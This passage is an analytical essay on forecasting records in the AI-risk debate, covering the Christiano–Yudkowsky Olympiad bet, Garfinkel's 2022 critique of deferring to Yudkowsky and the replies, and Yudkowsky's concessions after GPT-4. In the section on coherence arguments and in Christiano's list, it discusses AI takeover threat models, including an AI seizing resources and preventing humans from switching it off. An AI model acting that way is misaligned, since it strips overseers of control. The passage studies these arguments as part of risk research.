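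Yudkowsky did offer one guess, about translation. He thought a network of GPT-3's size must already contain enough understanding to translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker if someone found the right way to train it, possibly without a new design. Language models now translate fluently between the two languages. But Yudkowsky gave no date, and Christiano replied that he wouldn't find it surprising either, so the outcome doesn't favor either man's view.

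He also kept a rough tally of the evidence for and against Christiano's views, judging results after they came out. In October 2021 he noted "an iota of evidence" in Christiano's favour. In November, according to Christiano and colleagues, he thought that EfficientZero, a program that learned old video games from very little play, flatly contradicted Christiano's view of current AI.

### The Olympiad forecast

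They eventually found a question on which they differed and which time would settle, namely whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems over two days. A gold medal usually requires solving about five, though four are enough in some years.

Christiano first said that this was significantly more than five years away. He put the chance of success in 2024 at about 1%, then raised it to 2%, and put the chance by the end of 2025 below 4%. Someone mentioned that Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the chance at about 8% by 2025. Yudkowsky laughed at that figure and doubled it to "at least 16%". He thought theorem-proving might need only one good algorithm, as Go had. Christiano then looked through ten years of past problems. He found two contests in which he could imagine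 a machine winning gold and four more in which it seemed hard but possible. He raised his estimate to 8% for a gold medal and gave 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem of a contest.

Christiano (2022) recorded these numbers in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and asked Yudkowsky to raise his if he wanted more credit for being right. Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16% after emailing him.

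In July 2025 OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). The model worked under the students' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A betting market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

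Yudkowsky therefore did better on this question. To see how much better, divide the probability he gave to what happened by the probability Christiano gave:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

This number is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which to multiply your odds. Someone who thought the two men equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress should move from 50% to 67% in favour of Yudkowsky. Someone who had given him a 10% chance should move from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 2 to 9, or about 18%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, which would have been only weak evidence for his view.

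Even a factor of two may be too much. Christiano had first written that a loss should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own, but he withdrew this as a recommendation after a reader objected that neither man had spent long on the question. Both had thought a gold medal unlikely, and several others had not been so doubtful:

| Forecast | Chance of gold by 2025 | Likelihood ratio against Christiano |
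|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 1 |
| Metaculus, November 2021 | about 8% | about 1 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2 |
| A reader of Christiano's post | 30% | 3.75 |
| A play-money market, after one sceptic had bet it down from 58% | 40% | 5 |

The terms differed, in that Metaculus's version of the challenge, for instance, required the winning program to be public. But by the same arithmetic, the market beat Yudkowsky by slightly more than he beat Christiano. One reader who sided with Yudkowsky guessed at the time that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. Christiano thought this quite plausible, and said he would have preferred a question on which Yudkowsky held the more unusual view.

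Christiano also did better on the hardest problem. He had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve it. OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems but failed on the last, which was the hardest by Christiano's rule. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for this, so the two forecasts can't be compared numerically.

The medal was stronger evidence about AI than about the two forecasters. Christiano had said in advance that it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. He had also said it would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields where many companies compete, because few people had worked on theorem-proving, though that was no longer true by 2025.

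The winning method doesn't clearly favour either man. Wei stressed that OpenAI had not built a system specially for mathematics. The medal went to a descendant of GPT-3, a kind of system Yudkowsky had doubted in 2021. But its training involved more than extra layers, and he could count some of the additions among the missing ideas. In the same exchange, Christiano had predicted that developers would train powerful systems mostly to imitate people, then refine them with a smaller amount of feedback on longer tasks. That describes the language models of the next few years well. He had contrasted this approach with theorem-proving, which he expected to go less well, but language models turned out to be good at that too.

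Someone who started at even odds would need to see four wins of this size in a row to become more than 90% confident in one forecaster. Christiano had also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could risk a bold prediction too. They found no clear-cut disagreement of that kind that would be resolved before what Christiano called "the end of days".

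## The 2022 debate over deferring to Yudkowsky

Most people who worry about AI have no time to compare forecasts as closely as Christiano and Yudkowsky did, so they partly defer to someone who has. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky gave them a very bleak view to defer to when he announced on LessWrong, under a half-joking title, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish identified three claims in the post: that humanity is very likely doomed, because making AI safe is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work; that people should try to raise the log odds of survival; and that the way to do so is to think of the task as dying with dignity.

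If *p* is the chance of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of that. Doubling the odds always adds the same amount to the log odds, so going from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as going from 33% to 50%. Work can therefore be worth doing even for someone who expects it to fail, and Yudkowsky explicitly rejected giving up. Ladish accepted the first two claims for the sake of argument but found the third depressing. He preferred "playing to your outs", a card player's phrase for acting as if the few cards that could still save you will turn up.

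### Jotto on forecasting without scores

Later that spring, a LessWrong member called Jotto published *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). Yudkowsky had mocked the forecasters on Metaculus for slowly moving towards views he had reached six years earlier. Jotto compared him to a pundit who keeps warning of a recession, never says when, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto wrote that people who want a reputation for forecasting must publish their forecasts beforehand, word them so clearly that everyone will agree on the outcome, give numbers, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck.

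Yudkowsky had explained why he avoided naming years. He feared his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions, and he thought dwelling on dates harmed people's mental health. He admitted only that he behaved like someone whose median date for general AI fell well before 2050. Jotto asked how Yudkowsky could know his intuitions were any good if he never tested them, and cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that people get better at stating probabilities with practice. Jotto also doubted that someone who kept telling people they were doomed was protecting their mental health. But Jotto praised Yudkowsky for betting with the economist Bryan Caplan, and noted the Olympiad bet with Christiano.

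Jotto admitted that people who forecast well over three years may do no better than chance over thirty. A good Metaculus score is therefore limited evidence that someone can predict when general AI will arrive, though a bad score would still be a warning.

Hardly anything Yudkowsky wrote before 2010 meets the four conditions, so a critic who insists on them can't say that he has a bad track record, only that he has none. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, did argue that the record was bad, but he had to rely on evidence that met a looser standard.

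### Garfinkel's thesis and his six examples

Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* on the EA Forum on 19 June 2022. The forum belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Garfinkel argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more than to those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a large amount of time on the subject. (His earlier wording, which several critics quoted, required only that the person "seems smart" and had spent "a reasonable amount of time" on it.) His reasons were that Yudkowsky's track record was at best fairly mixed and that Yudkowsky tended to express dramatic views with too much confidence.

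Garfinkel recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and noted that Yudkowsky himself often warned against deference. Garfinkel put the chance that misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend) would cause an existential catastrophe this century at a few per cent, which he called extremely high. But he worried that people who accepted on trust that doom was nearly certain would neglect other dangers, become anxious and isolated, and make the movement look like a cult.

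He labelled his examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a full survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He thought the selection was fair because many readers already admired Yudkowsky and because Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. He also gave himself about a 50% chance of later wanting to correct something.

| What Yudkowsky did, according to Garfinkel | Period | Garfinkel's label |
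|---|---|---|
| Predicted nanotechnology by 2010, with extinction as the default result | Late 1990s | Fairly clear-cut |
| Predicted that his small team had a substantial chance of building general AI by 2010 | 2001 | Fairly clear-cut |
| Was highly confident of a sudden, local takeoff that needed little computing | 2008 | Somewhat disputable |
| Treated early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive | To the early 2010s | Somewhat disputable |
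| Treated "coherence arguments" as forceful | Mid-2010s | Somewhat disputable |
| Did not acknowledge this mixed record | To 2022 | Somewhat "meta" |

One reader illustrated the problem with such a list using the example of Alice, a woman everyone considers extremely moral. An investigator who searches her life for bad deeds will find some. Whether her admirers should think less of her depends on how hard the investigator looked and how many bad deeds they would have expected. If they expected worse, the list should raise their opinion of her. Garfinkel had not described his search, so his readers couldn't judge Yudkowsky this way.

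### Nanotechnology by 2010

In an essay he last revised in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology, machinery that would build objects atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He believed that Eric Drexler, the technology's best-known advocate, was guessing 2013. Yudkowsky wrote that laboratories could already make any DNA sequence, turn it into a protein, and put single atoms in place with a fine probe. He recalled a trend line for the smallest things people could handle, which would reach the size of an atom in about 2035, but he thought recent advances had overtaken it.

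Yudkowsky also wrote of "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" of a technology that could destroy the planet. He saw only two stable outcomes, superintelligence or extinction, and wanted superintelligence to come first. Garfinkel understood this fear to be a substantial part of why the Singularity Institute was founded, which was then trying to build advanced AI as fast as it could. Garfinkel thought the example was relevant to Yudkowsky's later view of AI because in both cases Yudkowsky was far more certain than most people that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

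Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this was like criticising someone for a school essay. At school, Habryka himself had believed that the American economy would collapse because the government was setting up global surveillance. He and Rob Bensinger pointed out that Yudkowsky had written much of the nanotechnology essay at about 17, though he was apparently about 20 when he gave the 2010 date. Garfinkel replied that teenagers with strange opinions rarely start an organisation and give it years of their lives. Bensinger agreed that this was unusual but thought it was to Yudkowsky's credit, because doing nothing about an alarming belief is worse.

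Bensinger accepted the missed date for nanotechnology as fair evidence that Yudkowsky expects technologies too soon. But he thought Yudkowsky was right that cheap nanotechnology would be extremely dangerous if it existed, and the "virtual certainty" may have referred only to some misuse, not extinction. It seems right to judge the timing and the danger separately. Because nobody has built the technology, the missed date does little to show that Yudkowsky exaggerates dangers.

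Another commenter counted a prediction from the same year as a success. In 1999 Yudkowsky also called 2020 the most realistic date for a seed AI to surpass humanity, when almost everyone else would have put the chance of such machines in the 2020s at roughly zero. That timing looks better given the state of AI in late 2026 than it did when the commenter wrote. But within two years Yudkowsky had replaced the date with one around 2008 or 2010, so he deserves only partial credit.

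One reader objected that nobody should count survival against a forecast of extinction, since nobody would be around to notice if it came true. Another reader replied with a hypothetical. Terrorists have tied you up beside a friend called Eli, who is 99% sure that a device across the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding each minute. Twelve hours pass without an explosion, and Eli says that the light fixture is probably a bomb too. If he was right about the first device, your chance of surviving this long was one in 2⁷²⁰, so you should doubt him about both. The first reader conceded the point but still felt uneasy about penalizing Yudkowsky for a forecast he could not have lived to see confirmed. Survivors can still check part of the forecast, and atom-by-atom manufacturing did not arrive.

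Habryka also defended the 2001 forecast about the institute's own AI by pointing to Yudkowsky's youth, and added that Yudkowsky had called it only a guess. But Bensinger called it "very dumb" to have believed that the institute's first, untested idea would succeed.

### How strong were the early arguments?

Each remaining example depends on whether the reader accepts a criticism of Yudkowsky's reasoning, because none involves a prediction that failed on a particular date. Habryka thought Yudkowsky was still approximately right about the sudden takeoff he had predicted in his exchange with Hanson, and said Christiano considered Hanson's predictions especially bad. Christiano replied that he had criticized Hanson's dates, not Hanson's forecast that progress would be gradual and spread across many projects.

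Garfinkel's fourth example drew on criticism he had made in a set of slides and an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He had argued that the early case for AI risk, in Yudkowsky's essays and in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, relied on a fast takeoff that neither writer had established. If AI improves gradually, people have a chance to notice and correct bad behaviour in weaker systems. He also thought that even if most possible goals would be disastrous in a superintelligent machine, this is weak evidence about the goals engineers will give it, because they don't choose goals at random.

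Yudkowsky recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50% in those years. Garfinkel thought this was much higher than the arguments justified, and that Yudkowsky had written as if they were tight. Habryka, who himself put the chance above 50%, thought Yudkowsky had probably been underconfident. The 50% figure may have been too high, but it fits poorly with Garfinkel's claim about how Yudkowsky wrote, because people who find an argument decisive usually give its conclusion better than even odds.

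Habryka also denied that a fast takeoff had been a necessary premise. He thought it made little difference whether AI went from slightly below human level to far above it in a week or in four years. Garfinkel replied that in a 2016 exchange with Caplan, Yudkowsky had listed rapid gains in ability among three premises that together made the problem critical. He added that Bostrom's book discusses the speed of takeoff before machines' goals, and that several of MIRI's best-known papers have "intelligence explosion" in their titles.

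Habryka then agreed that a takeoff lasting between one week and ten years was a core premise, and added that almost nobody expected it to take longer. So Garfinkel was right about the texts, but the two men were using "fast" for very different lengths of time. An argument that depends on a takeoff within ten years is much harder to refute with the history of AI so far than one that depends on a takeoff within weeks.

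Bensinger defended Yudkowsky differently, arguing that how powerful general intelligence has been in history, and how badly human minds work, were enough to justify confidence in a fast takeoff. He thought the researchers who later found gradual takeoff more plausible were mistaken, and that their change of mind didn't show Yudkowsky's original confidence was unjustified.

Several defenders pointed to the opposite trend. Ngo wrote that effective altruists had moved strongly in Yudkowsky's direction over the previous decade, and that this was much better evidence than anything in Garfinkel's list. Gwern Branwen added that the organisations whose researchers now disagree with Yudkowsky would not exist without him. Garfinkel replied by imagining a forecaster who in 2020 gives a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. Russia then invades Ukraine, and most people raise their own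 estimates, though not nearly to 50%. They have moved towards the forecaster, who may still have been too confident. This answers the defenders' argument, because someone can be the first to see a danger and still overestimate it.

Another commenter corrected Branwen's history, which had described *Superintelligence* as Yudkowsky's ideas with an Oxford logo added. The commenter cited a December 1998 mailing list message in which Bostrom told Yudkowsky that a machine could be highly intelligent without any wish to act morally. Yudkowsky had been arguing that a superintelligent machine should choose its own morality. At least one central idea in the case for AI risk therefore seems to have gone from Bostrom to Yudkowsky.

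### The coherence arguments

A coherence argument starts from the idea that inconsistent preferences can leave a person worse off. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. A trader can charge them a penny for each swap, and after three swaps they hold the fruit they started with and have lost three pennies.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents that avoid such traps. If an agent's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, one of which rules out going round in circles, then the agent acts as if it gave every outcome *x* a number *u*(*x*), its utility, and always chose the gamble with the highest expected utility:

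*p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + *p*₃*u*(*x*₃) + …

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the first outcome, and so on. In the mid-2010s some writers used this theorem to support the case for AI risk, roughly as follows:

1. A very intelligent AI will not waste resources in ways that people can spot.
2. To us it will therefore look as if it is maximising the expected value of some utility function.
3. Whatever that function rewards, the AI will nearly always do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off.
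4. So by default it will take control from people.

Garfinkel pointed to a 2016 talk in which Yudkowsky put an argument of this kind at the front. Garfinkel also endorsed an objection by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, that the third step doesn't follow from the second because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches is perfectly coherent if its utility function scores twitching highest, and it has no use for more resources. We therefore can't infer from the theorem alone whether an AI will want things in the world.

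Shah then joined the discussion to say that his objection was narrower than people thought. He had some sympathy for another argument, which is that people will build AI to get things done, and a good way to do that is to keep beliefs about the world separate from goals. AI built that way would have real goals, and if they were bad, the third and fourth steps would follow. Shah thought most listeners would take the faulty version from Yudkowsky's talk, as he once had from similar rhetoric. But Yudkowsky might have had the better version in mind and lost the details when he shortened it.

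Habryka said he had spent more than five hours looking into this and found no sign that anyone at MIRI had based the case on the theorem alone. He considered the better version of the argument one of the main reasons to fear AI, because competition rewards systems that don't waste resources. Bensinger cited a similar argument by the researcher Katja Grace, that inconsistent systems come under pressure to become more goal-directed. Garfinkel had written that people seldom made coherence arguments any more, and took this as a sign that the objections had succeeded. Given these replies, the example shows that Yudkowsky explained an argument badly in 2016, but not that he overrated it.

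A reader added a possible case of overconfidence from physics. In 2008 Yudkowsky had called the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event really happens, an obvious fact. The reader thought the interpretation might well be true but that Yudkowsky was too sure of it. A physicist answered that if it is true, Yudkowsky deserves more credit for being more sure, as someone would for insisting that five and five make ten. The reader replied that the evidence might justify 99.9% confidence but not 99.99999%. Christiano largely shared Yudkowsky's view of the physics but objected to his comparing it to the fact that the Earth goes round the Sun, because that fact would survive even if physicists turned out to be deeply wrong about their theories, while many-worlds might not. No experiment has settled whether many-worlds is true, so nobody can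 score the prediction.

### Had Yudkowsky admitted his mistakes?

Garfinkel's last criticism was that Yudkowsky did not seem to have ever taken his failed forecasts into account. Yudkowsky had publicly disowned his earliest work. But as Garfinkel remembered it, when Yudkowsky disowned that work he explained why he had been slow to worry about misaligned AI, and did not examine why his forecasts had failed.

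Bensinger answered that Yudkowsky had written a series of about 20,000 words on his early errors, with posts titled *My Childhood Death Spiral* and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, among others. Habryka found a later passage in which Yudkowsky quotes the failed dates of "a certain teenaged futurist", meaning himself. Habryka read it as a plain admission that the young Yudkowsky hadn't known about cognitive biases or the use of probability distributions, though he granted that the reference was obscure. Garfinkel said he had been looking for a more specific statement from Yudkowsky that he had spent years fearing extinction by nanotechnology, had been wrong, and had used the lesson in estimating the risk from AI. Garfinkel hadn't found one, and nobody in the discussion produced one.

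Habryka also objected that the charge made no sense for the disputed examples. Yudkowsky still believed those arguments, so he would have been lying if he had apologised for them. A critic can say that he is wrong, or that he has changed his mind without admitting it, but not both at once about the same belief. That is a good objection, and it leaves only the two early forecasts. Yudkowsky had admitted that those were wrong. What was missing in 2022 was any account of what they imply about his confidence on AI, which is a smaller fault than Garfinkel's heading suggested. (He made further admissions after 2022, though about deep learning and not about nanotechnology.)

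### The price of original work

Ngo thought many people relied too much on Yudkowsky, but he voted against the post. He objected to concluding from a "mixed track record" that Yudkowsky deserved "no more deference than anyone else who has thought about it". He wrote that opening a new field is nothing like forecasting the weather, and that a mixed record is "the price of entry". In his view, most people with no embarrassing forecasts have never made a big claim about anything.

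Another commenter called Yudkowsky the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk between about 2004 and 2014, though he later thought Bostrom had been slightly better. He compared Yudkowsky to Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb years before his colleagues and also predicted that the Nazis would win the war. The commenter thought there were better reasons for caution than the old forecasts, because Yudkowsky was overconfident, explained some of his views badly, and didn't seem to listen to people who disagreed with him.

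Garfinkel replied that originality and reliability are separate qualities. He accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but argued that most people on the forum already took AI risk seriously. They now needed a probability, and it matters a great deal whether that is 5% or 99%.

Ngo also distrusted comparisons of calibration because some people report their inside view, meaning what their own model implies, while others report an all-things-considered view that allows for what everyone else thinks. The second group will usually sound more moderate and be better calibrated. Readers who defer to them for that reason are deferring to people who are themselves deferring, and the people who do the original thinking lose influence. Yudkowsky usually gives his inside view, so readers have to adjust his numbers to allow for that. Ngo's point is therefore a better argument for using Yudkowsky's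 ideas than for using his estimates.

### Two calculations

Shah thought Ngo was reasoning like a researcher, whose job is to have new ideas and who can use Yudkowsky's arguments while ignoring his probabilities. Shah thought people who must decide within the year where to give money can't ignore the probabilities. His main example was biosecurity work to prevent a pandemic that would wipe out humanity. That work only saves humanity if AI doesn't destroy it anyway, so its value is proportional to 1 minus the probability of doom from AI.

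| Chance of doom from AI | Share of the work's value that remains | Value falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 20 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

Shah put the chance of doom below 50%, and he had heard that Yudkowsky put it at about 99.99%. A funder who switched from Shah's figure to 99.99% would value biosecurity at least 5,000 times less.

The 99.99% figure was second-hand, as Shah himself said. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky's all-things-considered figure was less extreme, and Shah changed his mind somewhat in response. Another participant guessed 95%, and explained that Yudkowsky used figures like 99.99% for the chance of doom "without miracles", where a miracle is some way his own model turns out to be too pessimistic. At 95%, the gap between the two funders shrinks from a factor of 5,000 to a factor of 10.

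Ngo answered with an example that Shah had raised, an organisation to solve Yudkowsky's health problems so that he could do more research. Ngo assumed that its value depends mainly on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are right. He then worked through the effect of deferring in part:

1. Suppose Yudkowsky gives those claims a 90% chance and Ngo gives them 10%. Someone who switched completely from Ngo to Yudkowsky would value the organisation nine times as much.
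2. But nobody in the argument recommended a complete switch. Ngo's proposal was to treat Yudkowsky as twice as confident as he should be, which turns 0.9 into 0.45.
3. Give this corrected Yudkowsky 30% of the weight, and people who agree with Ngo the other 70%.
4. The result is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205.
5. Without any special weight for Yudkowsky the figure would have been about 0.1, so deferring to him roughly doubles the organisation's value.

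Ngo considered a factor of two very small when grant-makers are so uncertain about everything else. Shah called this a crazy way to judge a project. By the same method, a charity that deworms children would look only 1.4 times better to someone who gives its supporters a 70% chance of being right than to someone who gives them 50%. If supporters are 90% sure and critics 10% sure, no project could look more than nine times better to supporters than to critics.

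Shah and Ngo disagree because their calculations measure different things. Shah's factor of thousands comes from replacing one person's view with another's, and most of it disappears when people defer only in part. If Ngo's weights are applied to Shah's example, even with the 99.99% figure, the remaining value of biosecurity is 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.35. That is 30% less than 0.5, whereas full deference would make it 5,000 times less. Ngo's calculation leaves out how much the organisation would achieve if the claims were true. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky might expect to cut the risk by ten percentage points with better health and better management, and might expect everyone else in the field to cut it by a hundredth of a point. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much. But if Yudkowsky did believe it, even a small weight on his view would make the organisation look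 enormously valuable.

This last result shows what is wrong with averaging people's estimates. If you give 1% of your trust to someone who says their project is worth 10,000 times the alternative, the average comes out at more than 100 times the alternative, so all your money goes to their project. Ngo therefore proposed dividing resources among worldviews in proportion to how much you trust each one, and spending each share on whatever is most important according to that worldview. The person with 1% of your trust then gets 1% of the money, however large their claims. Ngo developed the idea the following month in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022), where he recommended deferring to other people's advice rather than to their probabilities.

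Shah accepted this as a reasonable method but pointed out that the shares still matter, since cutting someone's share from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the budget. They then had to ask how anyone should set the shares, and each gave rough marks out of ten to the possible tests:

| Test of a person | How easy it is to apply (Shah) | How well it predicts the value of their advice (Shah) | The same (Ngo) |
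|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of their stated beliefs | 5 | 3 | 2 for calibration, 3 for being right about the direction |
| Coherence of their worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| How well their past advice would have worked | 1 | 7 | No mark, but easier to apply than Shah thought |

Garfinkel had used the easiest test. On the third test, Ngo thought Yudkowsky did very well, because his advice had led people to start work on AI safety much earlier. Shah agreed that Yudkowsky's influence had probably been good, but was less sure how good. Several machine learning researchers had dismissed the subject as "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky", and Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell might have warned about AI without him. The marks are guesses, and Yudkowsky's standing depends heavily on which column of marks the reader believes.

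### Christiano's list

On the day Garfinkel's post came out, Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), partly in response to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. Yudkowsky's post had appeared earlier that month and gave many of the arguments that "death with dignity" had left out. Christiano agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity, and that this was much more likely than people wiping themselves out with destructive physical technologies. He also agreed that such systems could come soon, that there might be no clear warning, and that the world might respond uselessly even if everyone saw the danger.

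Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about how the danger would unfold. Yudkowsky stressed that people must succeed on the first attempt with an AI that could kill them. Christiano accepted this but thought they could learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand. He also expected AI to become useful for safety research before it became catastrophically dangerous. He thought less capable systems would transform research or cause more mundane disasters before any AI could defeat humanity with nanotechnology.

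Ngo recommended the list over Garfinkel's post. He thought its points of agreement reflected well on Yudkowsky's record, since many other researchers would accept them too. Garfinkel also thought the list was more useful than his own work, but he argued that newcomers can't judge every argument themselves. In his view, someone with no training in chemistry and ten hours to study the dangers of nanotechnology should spend most of that time finding out what informed people believe and how far to trust each of them.

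### What Garfinkel withdrew

After several days of argument, Garfinkel posted a long list of reflections. He now thought it fair to say that his central thesis lacked support. He had claimed that Yudkowsky's misses at least offset his originality and years of thought, but had hardly discussed how to weigh them. He thought he should have either defended that judgement or presented the post simply as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

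He also regretted not explaining how he had found his examples. A few years earlier he had read many old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and got the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage. After Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post, he decided to write about this and picked the first examples that came to mind. He then realised that they might be a biased sample. He didn't want to spend the time on a full survey, so he dropped the claim about every stage and called the examples cherry-picked.

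He would have said more clearly that he was only criticising high confidence in a fast takeoff, held before anyone had answered the main objections. He would have added caveats to the coherence example or left it out.

Garfinkel stood by the rest, including his view that the record suggested "a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions". Habryka objected that Garfinkel had again referred in his reflections to each stage of Yudkowsky's career, even though the only two strong examples came from the same very early stage. Garfinkel's evidence supports the claim of a bias in Yudkowsky's late teens and early twenties. His evidence for later decades consists of arguments that Yudkowsky's defenders still accept, so it can persuade only people who already think those arguments are weak.

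Garfinkel also argued that people deferred to Yudkowsky a lot. He said that "Death with dignity" had caused a stir despite containing no important new arguments, and that he couldn't imagine the same post doing so if someone else had written it. Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words of argument in the preceding months. Others doubted that many readers had finished them. One admitted that he had read *AGI Ruin* carefully because Yudkowsky wrote it, and would probably have skipped the same post by a stranger.

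Finally, Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's good influence on the world was no reason to defer to him. He imagined that Yudkowsky had written everything but published nothing, and that a magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads. In that case, Yudkowsky's beliefs would be exactly as reliable as they are now. A commenter replied that publishing is itself evidence, because Yudkowsky had judged correctly that these ideas were important enough to spread. That is a fair correction, but publishing is evidence only that he knows what deserves attention, which Garfinkel had never denied, rather than how likely doom is.

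The two sides disagreed less about how much to defer to Yudkowsky than the tone of the argument suggested. Bensinger thought people deferred to Yudkowsky far too much, because they deferred to everyone too much, and wanted them to build their own models instead. But he would have given Yudkowsky a large share of whatever deference remained. Ngo and Shah thought Yudkowsky's probabilities were too high. The commenter who had compared Yudkowsky to Szilard advised people to accept his view that humanity is probably doomed, but not that the chance is 99%.

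## What the early writers conceded after GPT-4, 2023 to 2026

Garfinkel complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky had never explained what his failed forecasts implied about his later ones. OpenAI released GPT-4 nine months later, and by early April 2023 Yudkowsky had admitted in two long interviews that he had been wrong about language models. The other admissions since then have also been a few sentences each, in a conversation or essay about something else.

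### Yudkowsky's view just before GPT-4

In February 2023, before GPT-4 was released, Yudkowsky appeared on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. According to the *Full Transcript*, he said the danger from ChatGPT itself was zero. He called GPT-3 a big leap forward and ChatGPT a commercial version of it, and said it was unclear whether ChatGPT's intelligence was more general than a chimpanzee's. He did not think training networks to predict text would end the world, but added that maybe it would, "in like GPT-7".

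Yudkowsky's main reason was that language models were unreliable. He thought they suited jobs where being right 80% of the time is enough, but not jobs that need 99.999%. The difference matters most in long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and each must go right, a system that gets 80% of steps right will finish about one attempt in five billion, while one that gets 99.999% right will finish 999 in 1,000. He hoped that nobody would fix this and that a ten-year slump in AI would follow, though he didn't predict either.

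That description is now out of date. Agents built on language models carry out long, multi-step tasks. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude, under human supervision, led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026.

The Bankless hosts also asked whether the money pouring into AI alarmed him. He answered that he had been alarmed since 2015, when it became obvious "that this is how it was going to go down". He was talking about investment and doesn't seem to have meant that he foresaw language models, since in 2021 he still doubted that anyone could reach human-level AI by enlarging GPT-3.

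### "GPT-4 is past where I thought"

Yudkowsky made the clearest admission about two weeks after GPT-4's release, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). He recalled that he used to say stacking more layers of transformers would not lead all the way to general AI. He then said that GPT-4 was "past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us", and that when this happens you should notice it and say oops. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he agreed. He also credited Gwern Branwen with having been more correct.

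He had held two beliefs, that stacking layers would not reach general AI and that the approach would stop short of GPT-4. GPT-4 refuted only the second, because it was not a general AI in his sense. He could have defended the first on that ground but chose not to. He had never quantified where the approach would stop, so nobody can say how far off he was. His closest estimate was a 2021 guess that gradient descent without much general intelligence would reach its limit below the ability of the least able people.

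A LessWrong member cited the interview as proof that Yudkowsky had thought neural networks wouldn't work. Branwen asked which neural networks the member meant, since researchers have revived the idea several times in different forms. He thought Yudkowsky had doubted only that deep learning, the latest form, would get from early successes like AlphaGo to general AI. If so, Yudkowsky could have believed all along that another kind of network would eventually get there. Branwen's distinction is correct and matters for quoting Yudkowsky accurately. But it barely improves Yudkowsky's forecasting record, because believing that some network would eventually work gave nobody a reason to study deep learning.

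### The interview with Dwarkesh Patel

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Yudkowsky the day after *Time* magazine published Yudkowsky's call for an end to large AI training runs. Patel asked whether language models could lead to general AI, and Yudkowsky said he didn't know. He said GPT-4 had gone further than he expected from stacking layers, but that OpenAI had not disclosed how it built the model and might have done more than stack layers.

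He also said that he now expected more surprises in the same direction, and had allowed for them so that he would not be "predictably updating in the same direction every time like an idiot". He was applying a rule of probability. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities you might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely you are to end up at each:

*P*(now) = *P*(good news) × *P*(after good news) + *P*(bad news) × *P*(after bad news)

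Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that language models will lead to general AI. They also think there is a 90% chance the next model will impress them enough to raise this to 40%, and a 10% chance it will disappoint them and lower it to 5%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 36.5%, so they should raise their estimate to about that now instead of waiting for the next model. If progress keeps surprising someone in the same direction for several years, that is a sign they have not done this.

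Yudkowsky then said he was "no longer willing to say that GPT-6 does not end the world". This was a small change from his remark about GPT-7 a few weeks earlier. His statement is hard to score because OpenAI decides which model gets which number. OpenAI has since released models called GPT-5 and GPT-6, and neither ended the world. But he had said only that he would not rule out disaster from GPT-6, and he had given GPT-5 a better than even chance of being survivable. A sceptic who was certain the world would survive GPT-5 therefore gave that outcome less than twice the probability he did.

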